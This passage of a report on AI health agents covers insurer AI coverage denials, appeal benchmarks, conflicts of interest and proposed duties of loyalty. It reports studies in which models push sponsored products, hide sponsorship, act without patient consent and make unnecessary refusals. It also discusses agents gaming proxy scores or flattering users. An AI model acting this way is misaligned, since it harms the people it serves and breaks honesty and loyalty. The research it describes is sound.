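An insurer that considered only its own finances would count the full $20,000 as a loss. Even an insurer that also valued its members' health would have a reason to refuse, because at $100,000 per QALY the same money could buy other members 0.20 QALY, twice what this patient would gain. The patient may have preferred such a rule when she was well and comparing premiums, but now that she is ill, she pays about 2% of the bill and receives all of the health gain.

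An agent could help her in two different ways. Suppose 0.10 QALY is an average, and a quarter of patients gain 0.25 while the rest gain 0.05. If the agent finds evidence in her records that she belongs to the first group, the treatment is worth $25,000 to her. This is more than the full cost, so by its own standard the insurer should approve it. If she belongs to the second group, the treatment is worth only $5,000 to her. The agent might still win approval by sending letters until the insurer gives up. She would then be $4,500 better off, but the other members would pay $20,000.

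### One model on three sides

A language model can argue for the patient, the clinician or the insurer. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who might or might not benefit from growth hormone, and told it to act in turn as the treating physician, the insurance company and the boy's parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment when it acted as the hormone specialist and gave a scientifically grounded argument for refusal when it acted as the insurer.

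Both answers could be reasonable, and Yu and colleagues describe the utilities of competing parties as fundamentally incompatible. A patient would find it hard to tell whether a well-argued refusal comes from the evidence or from an instruction she can't see.

The demonstration used one case and a 2023 model, and no published test appears to have repeated it with current models. The newer evidence is indirect. Basu measured modest shifts, which suggest that stated preferences may steer a model less than a complete role does. Chandak and colleagues consider it an open question whether one model can express different sets of values on demand. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) tests role instructions more systematically, in triage and patient-safety tasks, but its medical roles are an emergency physician and an emergency nurse, not an insurer or a parent.

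Showing a model examples is an unreliable way to steer it. Harvard Magazine describes a test in which Kohane looked at 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should take priority, and compared his choices with those of three models. When he showed the models sample decisions, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his and Claude's moved further away. The operator of a health agent would therefore need to test whether an instruction to put the patient first changes the advice.

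### How insurers use AI to decide on coverage

Many insurers require prior authorization, so a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. This is common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. These plans made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive and a prominent critic of the industry.

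The best-known dispute over AI in these decisions concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate leads a class action filed in November 2023.

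The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed these refusals won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those few may have had unusually strong cases or unusually persistent relatives, so we can infer little from their results about the other 99.8%. The 90% figure is therefore not an error rate for all the refusals, though people often quote it as one.

UnitedHealth has denied that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It has described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and has said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Potter's account of naviHealth's internal documents casts doubt on this. He reports that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the prediction served as a target even if a person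 signed each decision.

By late September 2026, the case had survived a major challenge and UnitedHealth had been required to hand over internal information. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. Cigna is fighting a separate suit over a system that, according to the complaint, let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

The second example is WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a government pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a short list of services, but since 1 January 2026 the pilot has required it for more than a dozen further procedures in those states. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) criticises the programme, but first sets out the argument for it, which is that fee for service encourages doctors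 to order care that patients don't need. The clinic with a $1,500 profit in the invented case has this incentive.

WISeR counters this with the opposite incentive. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and they can earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay a claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). CMS, which runs Medicare, says that clinicians decide whether to recommend nonpayment and that the programme doesn't change what Medicare covers (The Dispute Index, 2026, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*). The rules require a human clinician to review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

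The loss of payment is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on patients appealing. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. At roughly those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment for only about one refusal in ten. If personal agents raised the share of refusals appealed to 60% and patients still won 80% of appeals, the company would lose its payment for nearly half of its refusals. The success rate would probably fall as patients appealed weaker cases, but unjustified refusals would still become much less profitable.

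The programme's first year has gone badly in several respects. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the government for records and released about 1,000 pages in September. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says they show widespread delays and refusals and include reports of harm to patients. CBS News had reported similar problems in June in *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026).

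EFF published more records in October with *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). They include letters from January to March in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of refusals. EFF opposes the programme, but CMS wrote the letters. They don't show how much of the trouble came from the AI, the payment scheme or a hurried launch.

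Congress has not stopped WISeR. A House committee took a step towards blocking it in June (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). On 16 July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The new requirements still applied in November.

### Can an agent win an appeal?

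An appeal can go through several rounds. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents, follows the usual order. A nurse at the insurer checks the request against clinical criteria and can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician. After a refusal, the case can go to an independent reviewer and finally to an organisation outside the insurer. Each round has its own forms and deadlines, and many people give up. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of legal and medical texts for training and testing AI on coverage disputes, calls the process laborious and suggests that language models could usefully draft good appeal letters.

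Patients already use general-purpose AI for such disputes. In *The Human as Conductor*, Coravos describes suspecting that her insurer, Aetna, owed her money. She downloaded her records through an app called Flexpa and had Claude look for unpaid claims and write scripts for phone calls. An assistant service then called the insurer, which reissued cheques it had sent to an old address. She recovered hundreds of dollars in about 24 hours. Coravos founded a health technology company and has invested in Flexpa, so her experience may not be typical.

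*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested the quality of letters that doctors could send to insurers, which is easier to study than the letters' results. The clinical content was strong, but the administrative detail was weak. The models also differed in how well their letters addressed likely reasons for refusal, especially under step therapy, which requires patients to try a cheaper drug first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on this measure, while GPT-4o, an older model, received full credit in only half of the 16 step therapy scenarios.

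A patient who wins an appeal with a persuasive letter might have won without it. An 80% success rate among users of an appeal tool would be no better than the rate for all Medicare Advantage appeals in 2023. A fair test would randomly assign people with similar refusals to the tool or to ordinary help, and count everyone in both groups, including those who never appealed. The main benefit might well be that more people appeal. People with household incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a refusal, according to research cited in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026).

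BABA-Bench is the most detailed test of whether an agent can do a patient advocate's job. Vasudevan and colleagues built 47 simulated cases from real ones that expert advocates had reviewed. In one of the real cases, a patient with two kinds of public insurance needs a new walker. The advocate has to find out which plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker, all with the patient's permission. A typical simulation involves seven parties and 31 facts, most of which the agent has to discover. Some clinics don't answer the first call, and some contacts are no help.

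Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Fixed software rules, rather than another language model, graded each run. They checked whether the agent achieved every required outcome, had permission for each protected action, relied only on confirmed facts and avoided prohibited actions. The models achieved all the outcomes in 921 runs (47%) but failed at least one other check in 254 of those, so only 34% of all runs passed every check.

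Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but passed every check in only 52.5%. Across all models, 254 runs achieved the outcomes but broke at least one rule. Of these, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 included an action or message without proper evidence, and 88 included a prohibited action, with some runs having more than one fault. Most permission failures concerned the patient's consent. An agent can therefore get the patient her walker but also send her records to someone without her agreement.

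When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 30% to 92% for one and from 44% to 97% for the other. This suggests that giving agents tested procedures for common disputes would help. The team works at Baba, which shares its name with the benchmark. The simulated insurers also follow rules that real ones may not, so the pass rates don't measure how often real appeals would succeed.

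### Will both sides automate?

If patients' agents make appeals almost free, insurers will receive more of them and will probably use AI to answer. Clinics can also use AI to record every diagnosis that raises the bill. Coravos calls the likely result an "arms race with no referee". According to a Garner Health report she cites, healthcare spending on AI tripled to $1.4 billion in a year, and 89% of it went to back-office tools designed to increase providers' revenue.

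*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) explains how such a race could go wrong even if each program seems to work well. Suppose 1,000 clinics use billing agents whose errors are typically 10% of a bill. If the errors are independent, they nearly cancel out, and the typical error in the average bill is only about 0.3%. If the agents share a model and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error in the average bill is about 5%, and adding more clinics barely reduces it. Insurers' agents then learn from the inflated claims and refuse more of them, so billing, refusals and overhead all rise. The paper's experiments are about financial markets, and it applies the idea to medical billing only as an analogy.

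Administrative complexity costs US healthcare about $265.6 billion a year, according to an estimate that Vasudevan and colleagues cite. Automation could still reduce this if it made each dispute cheap enough. In 2023, Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 384,000 of 3.2 million refusals. If they had appealed all of them, the cost of handling each appeal would have had to fall by 88% to keep the total cost the same. That seems possible for work done by software, but less so for work done by the physicians and independent reviewers who decide difficult cases. Insurers might also respond with more refusals or more demands for documents.

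The arms-race argument is weaker when the extra appeals are justified. Overturning a wrongful refusal corrects an error, and if enough patients do it, the insurer may decide such refusals are no longer worth the trouble. Requiring insurers to publish how often they refuse each treatment and how often patients win on appeal would probably help. It would reward accurate decisions on both sides, whereas a better letter-writing program helps only the side that has it.

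### Why a clinician may disagree with the agent

Clinicians can also disagree with an agent for reasons unrelated to money. Even a doctor on a fixed salary could have good reason to reject an agent's suggestion, such as doubts about the quality of the evidence. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu) gives the example of an agent that concludes a patient's blood pressure control has worsened and recommends stronger treatment. The doctor would want to know whether the readings came from a reliable home monitor, a watch's estimate or the patient's own entries, and when they were taken. The recommendation would be much easier to accept if the agent attached this information.

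Xie and colleagues also describe a conflict over safety, in which an agent responds to high glucose sensor readings by suggesting more long-acting insulin to a patient with type 2 diabetes. Her specialist advises against it because she recently had episodes of low glucose that the sensor data didn't capture. In another example, an agent recommends frequent use of an over-the-counter painkiller to someone with kidney disease, which could damage the kidneys further. An agent may also have information that the doctor lacks, such as that a patient skips her tablets on days when she drives, while the doctor assumes that the dose is too low.

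Liability gives the doctor another reason to be cautious. She can't inspect how the agent reached its advice, but she may be held responsible if she follows it and the patient is harmed. Xie and colleagues warn that she could also increase her legal risk by ignoring a clearly relevant safety alert from an agent. They propose that she check important claims in proportion to the danger and record why she accepted or rejected them. They have not tested whether this is practical, and keeping these records takes time.

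Time is often the tightest limit. Vasudevan and colleagues cite figures showing that US doctors and their staff spend about 13 hours a week on prior authorization. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients who used language models throughout their care, found that patients used the models to prepare for appointments and negotiate treatment. One participant noted that the AI had listed "a large number of possible causes". A doctor with a full waiting room can't discuss each of them, and a patient may think a doctor who answers briefly isn't listening.

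The best evidence on these encounters comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China, where an average visit lasts about nine minutes. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly assigned patients with online bookings to receive either a link to a health chatbot or no link. The main analysis covered 11,666 visits in June and early July 2025. Patients used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which they had access.

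Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Total spending didn't change. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, so patients' requests probably influenced the decisions.

The requests didn't all start with the patients, though. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought it up in 59% of its replies. It usually added a warning about drugs but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this imbalance partly to developers' fear of liability. Whatever the cause, the chatbot's replies added another set of priorities to a consultation that already had to balance the patient's and the doctor's.

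Access had a mixed effect on the doctor-patient relationship. Doctors found patients with access easier to talk to and better informed, but less likely to follow advice. Those patients reported lower satisfaction and less smooth communication. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those with access, so these results are much less certain than the prescription figures. The trial also didn't measure long-term changes in patients' health, so lower compliance could mean that they avoided unnecessary treatment or that they refused treatment they needed.

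### When one patient's gain is another's loss

An antibiotic may shorten one person's infection slightly, but each use also encourages resistant bacteria that can infect others. Arrow discussed the same kind of problem with vaccination. Someone who refuses a vaccine puts other people at risk, and in an ideal market would have to compensate them. Arrow argued that because nobody can run such a market, society needs subsidies, taxes or compulsion. An agent that considered only its own patient's outcomes would ignore the harm to others, just as the patient might.

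In the Sichuan trial, the chatbot reduced antibiotic prescribing because it warned about side effects and misuse in most of the replies that mentioned antibiotics. Better-informed patients may therefore want fewer antibiotics, which benefits everyone. But this chatbot was cautious and gave general advice. An agent instructed to get its user the prescription she asks for could easily increase prescribing.

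The supply of appointments is closer to fixed. Suppose a specialist sees ten new patients a week, and an agent moves its patient from 60th to fifth on the waiting list. She is seen five and a half weeks sooner. The 55 people she passes each wait a tenth of a week longer, so together they lose as much time as she gains. The change is worthwhile if her condition is more urgent than theirs, but unfair if she moved up only because her agent called more often. If the agent instead finds a cancelled appointment that nobody else would have taken, she is seen sooner without delaying anyone else.

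When an agent secures a donated organ for its patient, another patient may die without it. If a kidney would give the agent's patient six more quality-adjusted life years and another patient eight, securing it would fully meet the agent's objective but cause a net loss of two.

One response is partial advocacy, in which the agent takes its patient's side and rules that apply to everyone protect other people. There are good reasons to divide the work this way. The agent has no information about who else is on the waiting list or how ill they are, so it is poorly placed to ration care. A hospital or transplant service can compare patients and apply the same criteria to all of them. The patient also needs to trust her agent with facts that weaken her claim, such as missed doses, and she might hide them from an agent that could use them to help someone else. Finally, insurers and clinics already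 have software that serves their interests, so a neutral agent would leave the patient as the only party without an advocate.

One argument against agents that pursue a single patient's goals is that many healthcare rules work only because breaking or stretching them takes effort. A clinic may let anyone ask for an urgent appointment, assuming that few people will exaggerate, but an agent could learn which words get the earliest slot and use them every time. Patients further down the waiting list have nobody to object on their behalf, whereas a court has a judge and a lawyer for the other side. A popular agent also acts for millions of people, so the way it describes symptoms can change who gets care across a whole health system.

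Unequal access makes this worse. Xie and colleagues warn of an "attention gradient", in which patients with detailed AI summaries receive more of the doctor's time than those without. Chen and colleagues found no effect on patients who saw the same doctors but had no chatbot. This suggests that the chatbot didn't harm other patients while few people used it, but its benefits didn't reach them either. Chatbot users were more often young, male and employed, which is not the group with the greatest medical need.

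Advocating for one patient therefore seems defensible only if the agent follows rules that would still work if every patient had an agent. It could present the patient's strongest truthful case, but not exaggerate pain, hold several appointments at once or hide a fact that a transplant team needs. In the BABA-Bench results, more than a quarter of agents' successes broke a rule, which suggests that current agents can't yet be relied on to do this. Clinics and hospitals would also have to adapt. Xie and colleagues recommend that they set priorities by medical urgency and vulnerability, not by the quality of an AI summary, and offer standard forms and staff help to patients without an agent.

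The patient's own goals may also be less selfish than her agent assumes. Arrow observed that people seem to care more about improving other people's health than about improving other aspects of those people's welfare. Before pressing for an earlier appointment, an agent could tell her that the clinic fills urgent slots from a waiting list and ask whether she can manage until next week. Some patients would agree to wait, and an agent that didn't ask them would be pressing for an earlier appointment they didn't want.

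## Can the company running the agent be made loyal to the patient?

An agent can argue well against an insurer and still favour the company that runs it. That company chooses the agent's commercial partners, so if the agent suggests another blood test, the patient would find it hard to tell whether someone earns a fee from the suggestion.

### How the company could gain

Advertising is the best-documented conflict of interest. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the US with adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the ads were earning about $100 million a year within six weeks. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT's answers remain independent of the ads and that conversations stay private. It also says on a help page that it places no ads near conversations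 about personal health, although some health companies may advertise elsewhere in ChatGPT.

These promises are unclear in some cases, because ChatGPT can use connected health records in any conversation, even on the free plan. For example, if it picks a restaurant because of a user's coeliac disease, OpenAI has to decide whether that conversation is about health. But no published study appears to show that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's health advice.

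Some companies also sell the next step that an agent might recommend. Apple's redesigned app will offer a $119 blood test, and Amazon owns the One Medical clinics. Whether these sales affect the advice is unknown. Copilot Health can search for doctors, so Microsoft could in principle rank doctors higher if they pay, and a company could similarly earn commissions on drugs its agent recommends. For now, these are only possible incentives. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes a similar problem with Amazon's shopping agent. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives.

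A company may also profit when patients use its agent for longer. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies design conversational agents to maximise engagement, which can reward flattering users over correcting them. A health agent might keep a worried user coming back by raising one more thing to check. The strength of this incentive depends on how the company makes money. A business funded by advertising gains from each extra conversation, while one funded by subscriptions wants users to renew but pays for every reply.

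Health data could also make advertising more profitable. *OpenAI ad policy update puts healthcare AI governance back in focus*, by the email-security company Paubox, quotes OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 2026, which allows OpenAI to receive information from advertisers about users' purchases and use it to measure how well ads work. This does not show that OpenAI sells health records to advertisers.

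A company can even benefit at the patient's expense without selling anything. In the Sichuan trial, for example, the chatbot recommended tests freely, and Chen and colleagues point out that patients and the health system pay for those tests, not the developer.

### Do models go along with a sponsor?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a commercial incentive changes what an agent recommends. In the study, 23 models acted as assistants on a travel website. Their instructions encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or another that cost about half as much.

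Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a related test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. When Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

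These results give little reason to assume that a model will protect users from its operator by default, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and models may be more careful about medicine than about flights. Wu and colleagues also asked models to promote payday lenders, who offer expensive short-term loans, to people in financial distress. GPT-5.1 did so 71% of the time, although the loans would probably have harmed those people.

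*Loyalty Capture* (2026) examined how models advise a company when an executive's bonus depends on the decision. In one trial, ending a research programme would save $75,000, enough to lift the company's projected income above the $9.8 million that would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models could mention such a bonus and still treat it as a business reason for the cut, rather than as a conflict of interest to set aside. A health agent might likewise tell a patient about a commission and still let it influence the advice.

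### What a duty of loyalty would add

The law firm ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) distinguishes two duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. The duty of care concerns how well they do the work, and the duty of loyalty concerns whose interests they put first. A surgeon who makes a preventable error may breach the duty of care, while a doctor who accepts payments that bias her choice of treatment may breach the duty of loyalty.

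An agent could meet a high standard of care and still be disloyal, for example by recommending an accurate, safe blood test that the patient doesn't need. Product liability law would offer the patient little help, because it mainly covers defects and injuries. A doctor's duty of loyalty doesn't remove financial incentives, as fee-for-service payment shows, but it gives the patient someone to hold responsible.

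Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They would not place it on the software, which has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They also doubt that courts will create the duty from existing law, because a legal agency relationship requires the client to control the agent's actions directly. They therefore call for legislation with at least four obligations:

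1. Companies disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. They don't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use, such as advertising or model training.
4. They obtain her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

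They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to assess a conflict of interest and an alternative to switch to. A patient may never see the options her agent rejected. If she has let it act without her approval, she might not learn of the conflict until after the purchase.

The proposed duty applies only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. This limit makes the proposal more practical, but it is unclear whether giving advice would count as using that authority. Health agents mostly explain and recommend, so a duty that began only when they booked or bought something would leave out much of their influence on patients.

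Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect private lawsuits to enforce the duty well. Most patients would never notice that an agent had steered them, and few would sue over an unnecessary $119 test. They also call for agents to carry verifiable identities and for companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most direct attempt to put such a duty into US law is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It then went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill is not law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which analyzed the introduced text, describes it as pending in committee and likely to change.

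The bill would let a user authorise a "custodial user agent" to act for her on large online platforms, which would have to give the agent the same access she has. In return, the agent's provider would register with the FTC and accept duties that users could not waive. The provider would have to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow the user's instructions and keep auditable records. It could not use her data for advertising, profiling or unrelated commercial purposes.

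This goes well beyond current promises about ads, but the bill may not cover many health agents. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) lists shopping, social media, personal finance and travel as examples of the agents' work. An agent that ordered a blood pressure monitor from a large online shop would probably be covered. One that only explained a result from a hospital portal might not be, since the duties come with registration for access to large platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its authority.

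### Can loyalty be tested?

A duty is easier to enforce if outsiders can check whether a company meets it. Greenwood (2026) built a test for this purpose in *Loyal Agent Evals*, commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. The test gives a model a contract that lists its duties, along with the user's limits and preferences, such as a maximum of $200 per purchase. The model then responds to 47 scenarios, 40 involving consumers and 7 involving businesses.

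Seven scorers apply fixed rules. One checks whether a commission influenced a recommendation and whether the agent disclosed the commission. Another checks whether the user had a chance to confirm a purchase, and a third checks whether the agent put a legal requirement above company policy. A language model then compares the whole response with a description of what a loyal agent should do.

Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. It passed the final judgment in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business scenarios. It also passed every check on confirming purchases, but a refusal counted as a pass because there was no purchase to confirm.

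The rule about commissions applied in only three scenarios, and the model passed all three. In another scenario, a loyal agent should have disclosed a 5% commission, but the scorer marked the rule not applicable because the test data contained no signal of a conflict. The test therefore gives very little evidence about how the model handles conflicts of interest.

All seven failures were unnecessary refusals. For example, the model declined to estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic because it treated its permission as limited to purchases. It also refused to recommend a restaurant. Greenwood concludes that instructions about loyalty should include a duty to act as well as limits.

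Greenwood also lists what the test doesn't cover, including deliberate manipulation, long conversations and incentives from the model's training. The scenarios are hand-picked, the model stood in for a real product, and it is unknown how much the language model's judgments vary. Greenwood's suggested additions include healthcare scenarios.

Greenwood's model had instructions to be loyal, while Wu and colleagues' models had instructions that encouraged them to favour sponsors. In both tests, the models often did what the operator wanted, so a company could run a disloyal agent on a well-behaved model.

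### A commission test for health advice

A health version of the test could vary only the operator's commission. Suppose the woman with an HbA1c of 6.2% asks what to do next. She could repeat the HbA1c test at her clinic after she finishes her prednisone, at no cost to her, or buy a partner's $150 panel of blood tests now. Assume independent doctors have agreed that the panel would add nothing useful in her case.

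The tester would run the same conversation 200 times at each commission rate. Wu and colleagues used rates of 1%, 10% and 20% in one of their experiments, and a health test would add a condition with no commission. These results are invented:

| Commission on the panel | Share of replies that recommend the panel | Change from no commission |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | – |
| 1% | 11% | +1 percentage point |
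| 10% | 22% | +12 points |
| 20% | 35% | +25 points |

The one-point rise could easily be chance, but the 25-point rise could not, because its margin of error is only about 8 points. If a million people were in her position, a 20% commission would lead to 250,000 extra recommendations. If patients followed them all, they would spend $37.5 million on unnecessary tests, and the company would earn $7.5 million in commission. Smaller effects also matter but are harder to detect. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take nearly 4,000 conversations in each group.

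Two further comparisons would make the results easier to interpret. The tester could assign the same fee to a company unrelated to the operator, much as *Loyalty Capture* compares different beneficiaries. If the advice changed only when the operator earned the fee, that would rule out a general response to the word "commission". The test should also include patients who need the panel. A loyal agent would recommend it to them at every commission rate, so an agent that avoided all its partners' products would fail.

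The test would miss incentives that never appear in the instructions. A company could train the model on examples that favour its partners, or connect the agent to only one laboratory. Auditors could look for this by comparing the agent's advice before and after a partnership began, although unrelated updates to the model could also explain a change. They would probably also need access to the company's contracts and training objectives.

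### Objections to the duty

Legal scholars debated a similar duty before conversational agents became common. Jack Balkin proposed that online platforms should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company makes its money from users' data and attention, the two duties constantly conflict. Khan and Pozen also worried that a weak duty to users could distract from stronger reforms, such as changing the business model.

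Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in healthcare and finance already manage duties to both shareholders and patients or clients, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. This answers the narrower legal point, because Congress can require a company to give up profits that come from disloyalty. The economic objection is harder to answer, because a regulator would struggle to police thousands of small choices if most of the company's income depended on making them in its own favour. ZwillGen suggests that regulators could also ban payment arrangements that put a developer's revenue in conflict with users' outcomes, which would leave fewer choices to police.

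Others object that "best interests" is too vague to enforce. Erickson gives the example of an agent that refuses to tell a user which vape is best because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson argues that a loyal adviser should warn her but usually still give her the information. Whether to refuse would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects other people. This leaves difficult cases, but a ban on self-dealing doesn't need to resolve them. Two doctors might disagree about whether a patient should take a new drug, yet agree that a commission shouldn't affect the recommendation. Similarly, the commission test can detect a change in the advice even when nobody knows which advice is best.

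A duty could also make agents too cautious, as Greenwood's results suggest. A company that fears lawsuits might have its agent send every user to a doctor or refuse to name any laboratory that pays the company. Patients would lose useful advice, and some would spend time or money on unnecessary appointments. Regulators could limit this by counting unjustified refusals as failures too.

Greenwood cites legal technology as evidence that a duty of loyalty can work for software, though some technology companies might say it can't. Software suppliers to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent within set limits, because lawyers could otherwise put their clients' legal privilege at risk. Hospitals could ask for similar terms, but an individual patient has much less bargaining power. The consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok included no such duties when Greenwood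 reviewed them in April 2026.

### Other ways to align the company with the patient

Subscriptions make a company less dependent on advertisers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects that duties like those in the AI AGENT Act could push providers towards subscriptions. But paying doesn't guarantee loyalty. OpenAI included its paid Go plan in its advertising trial, and Greenwood found that a higher tier generally gave customers more access to a product without changing the company's legal obligations. A subscription company can still earn commissions. People who can't afford to pay would remain on the versions with the strongest conflicts of interest.

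Public funding would remove the influence of advertisers and shareholders. The US government is already paying to develop a heart-care agent through ADVOCATE. But a public health service has a limited budget, so its agent might discourage expensive care, as a clinic paid a fixed sum might. The service could at least publish the agent's instructions and let outsiders test them.

A patient could also run an open model, which anyone can download and use. The main advantage is that she would write the instructions herself, but this would not guarantee that the model was loyal to her. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten open models, the models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials. The developer's training could still favour certain products, and she would have to secure her records herself.

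Maier and colleagues found that asking first for a neutral comparison table is a simpler defence that anyone can use. When users did this, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in only 1% of trials. The woman with the 6.2% result could ask for a table of her options with their costs, benefits and any payments to the company. The table would help less if the agent had no information about the free test at her clinic. Maier and colleagues also doubt that informed users and price-comparison sites can prevent the promotion of harmful products.

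Patients might also choose what to reveal. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) proposes algorithms that choose which data a user should share to get the most useful predictions from a biased system. They rely on the system's owner needing to serve users well enough to keep them. A patient might avoid expensive recommendations by hiding her income, since many models in Wu and colleagues' study favoured the sponsor more often with wealthier users. But the advice could become dangerous if she also hid her prednisone prescription.

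A company has a reason to behave well if patients can leave it. The AI AGENT Act would let users choose among competing agents and withdraw an agent's authority. But a patient can leave over disloyalty only if she notices it, and a new agent would lack the information the old one had gathered about her. Switching would be easier if she could take a readable copy of her goals, preferences and past decisions with her. Davis Wright Tremaine lists four main components of the bill, and none of them would require this.

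## How can an agent harm the patient it serves?

An agent that earns no commissions and answers to no insurer can still harm its patient. It might raise a score without improving her health, agree with her when she is wrong, overlook an emergency, rely on an outdated record, or worry her for no reason. A duty of loyalty would do little to prevent these failures, because an agent can fail in all these ways while working only for her.

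### When the score improves but the patient doesn't

A proxy such as a sleep score is useful as long as it rises and falls with what it stands for. Once an agent chooses actions for their effect on the score, it will tend to find ones that raise the score more than they improve the patient's health, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks his agent for help. His watch estimates sleep largely from movement, as most sleep wearables do, according to the trial protocol *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*. It can therefore mistake lying still for sleeping. The agent tries three suggestions for two weeks each, with these invented results:

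| Suggestion | Change in sleep score (0–100) | Change in how he rates his days (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Get up at the same time every day | +2 | +1.5 |
| Spend an extra hour in bed | +9 | −1 |
| Skip choir practice on Thursdays | +4 | −0.5 |

An agent that maximised the score would keep him in bed for the extra hour. He would spend much of it awake, and his insomnia could get worse, since a standard treatment for insomnia limits time in bed. Skipping choir could harm him even if the sleep data are accurate, because he may really sleep longer on Thursdays but he loses an evening he enjoys. An activity score has the same weakness, because an agent could raise it by urging someone with a sore knee to finish her daily steps.

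The agent could catch these mistakes by asking him how his days have been and dropping any suggestion that improves only the score. But if it started maximising his ratings instead, they would become a new proxy, and flattering him might be the easiest way to raise them.

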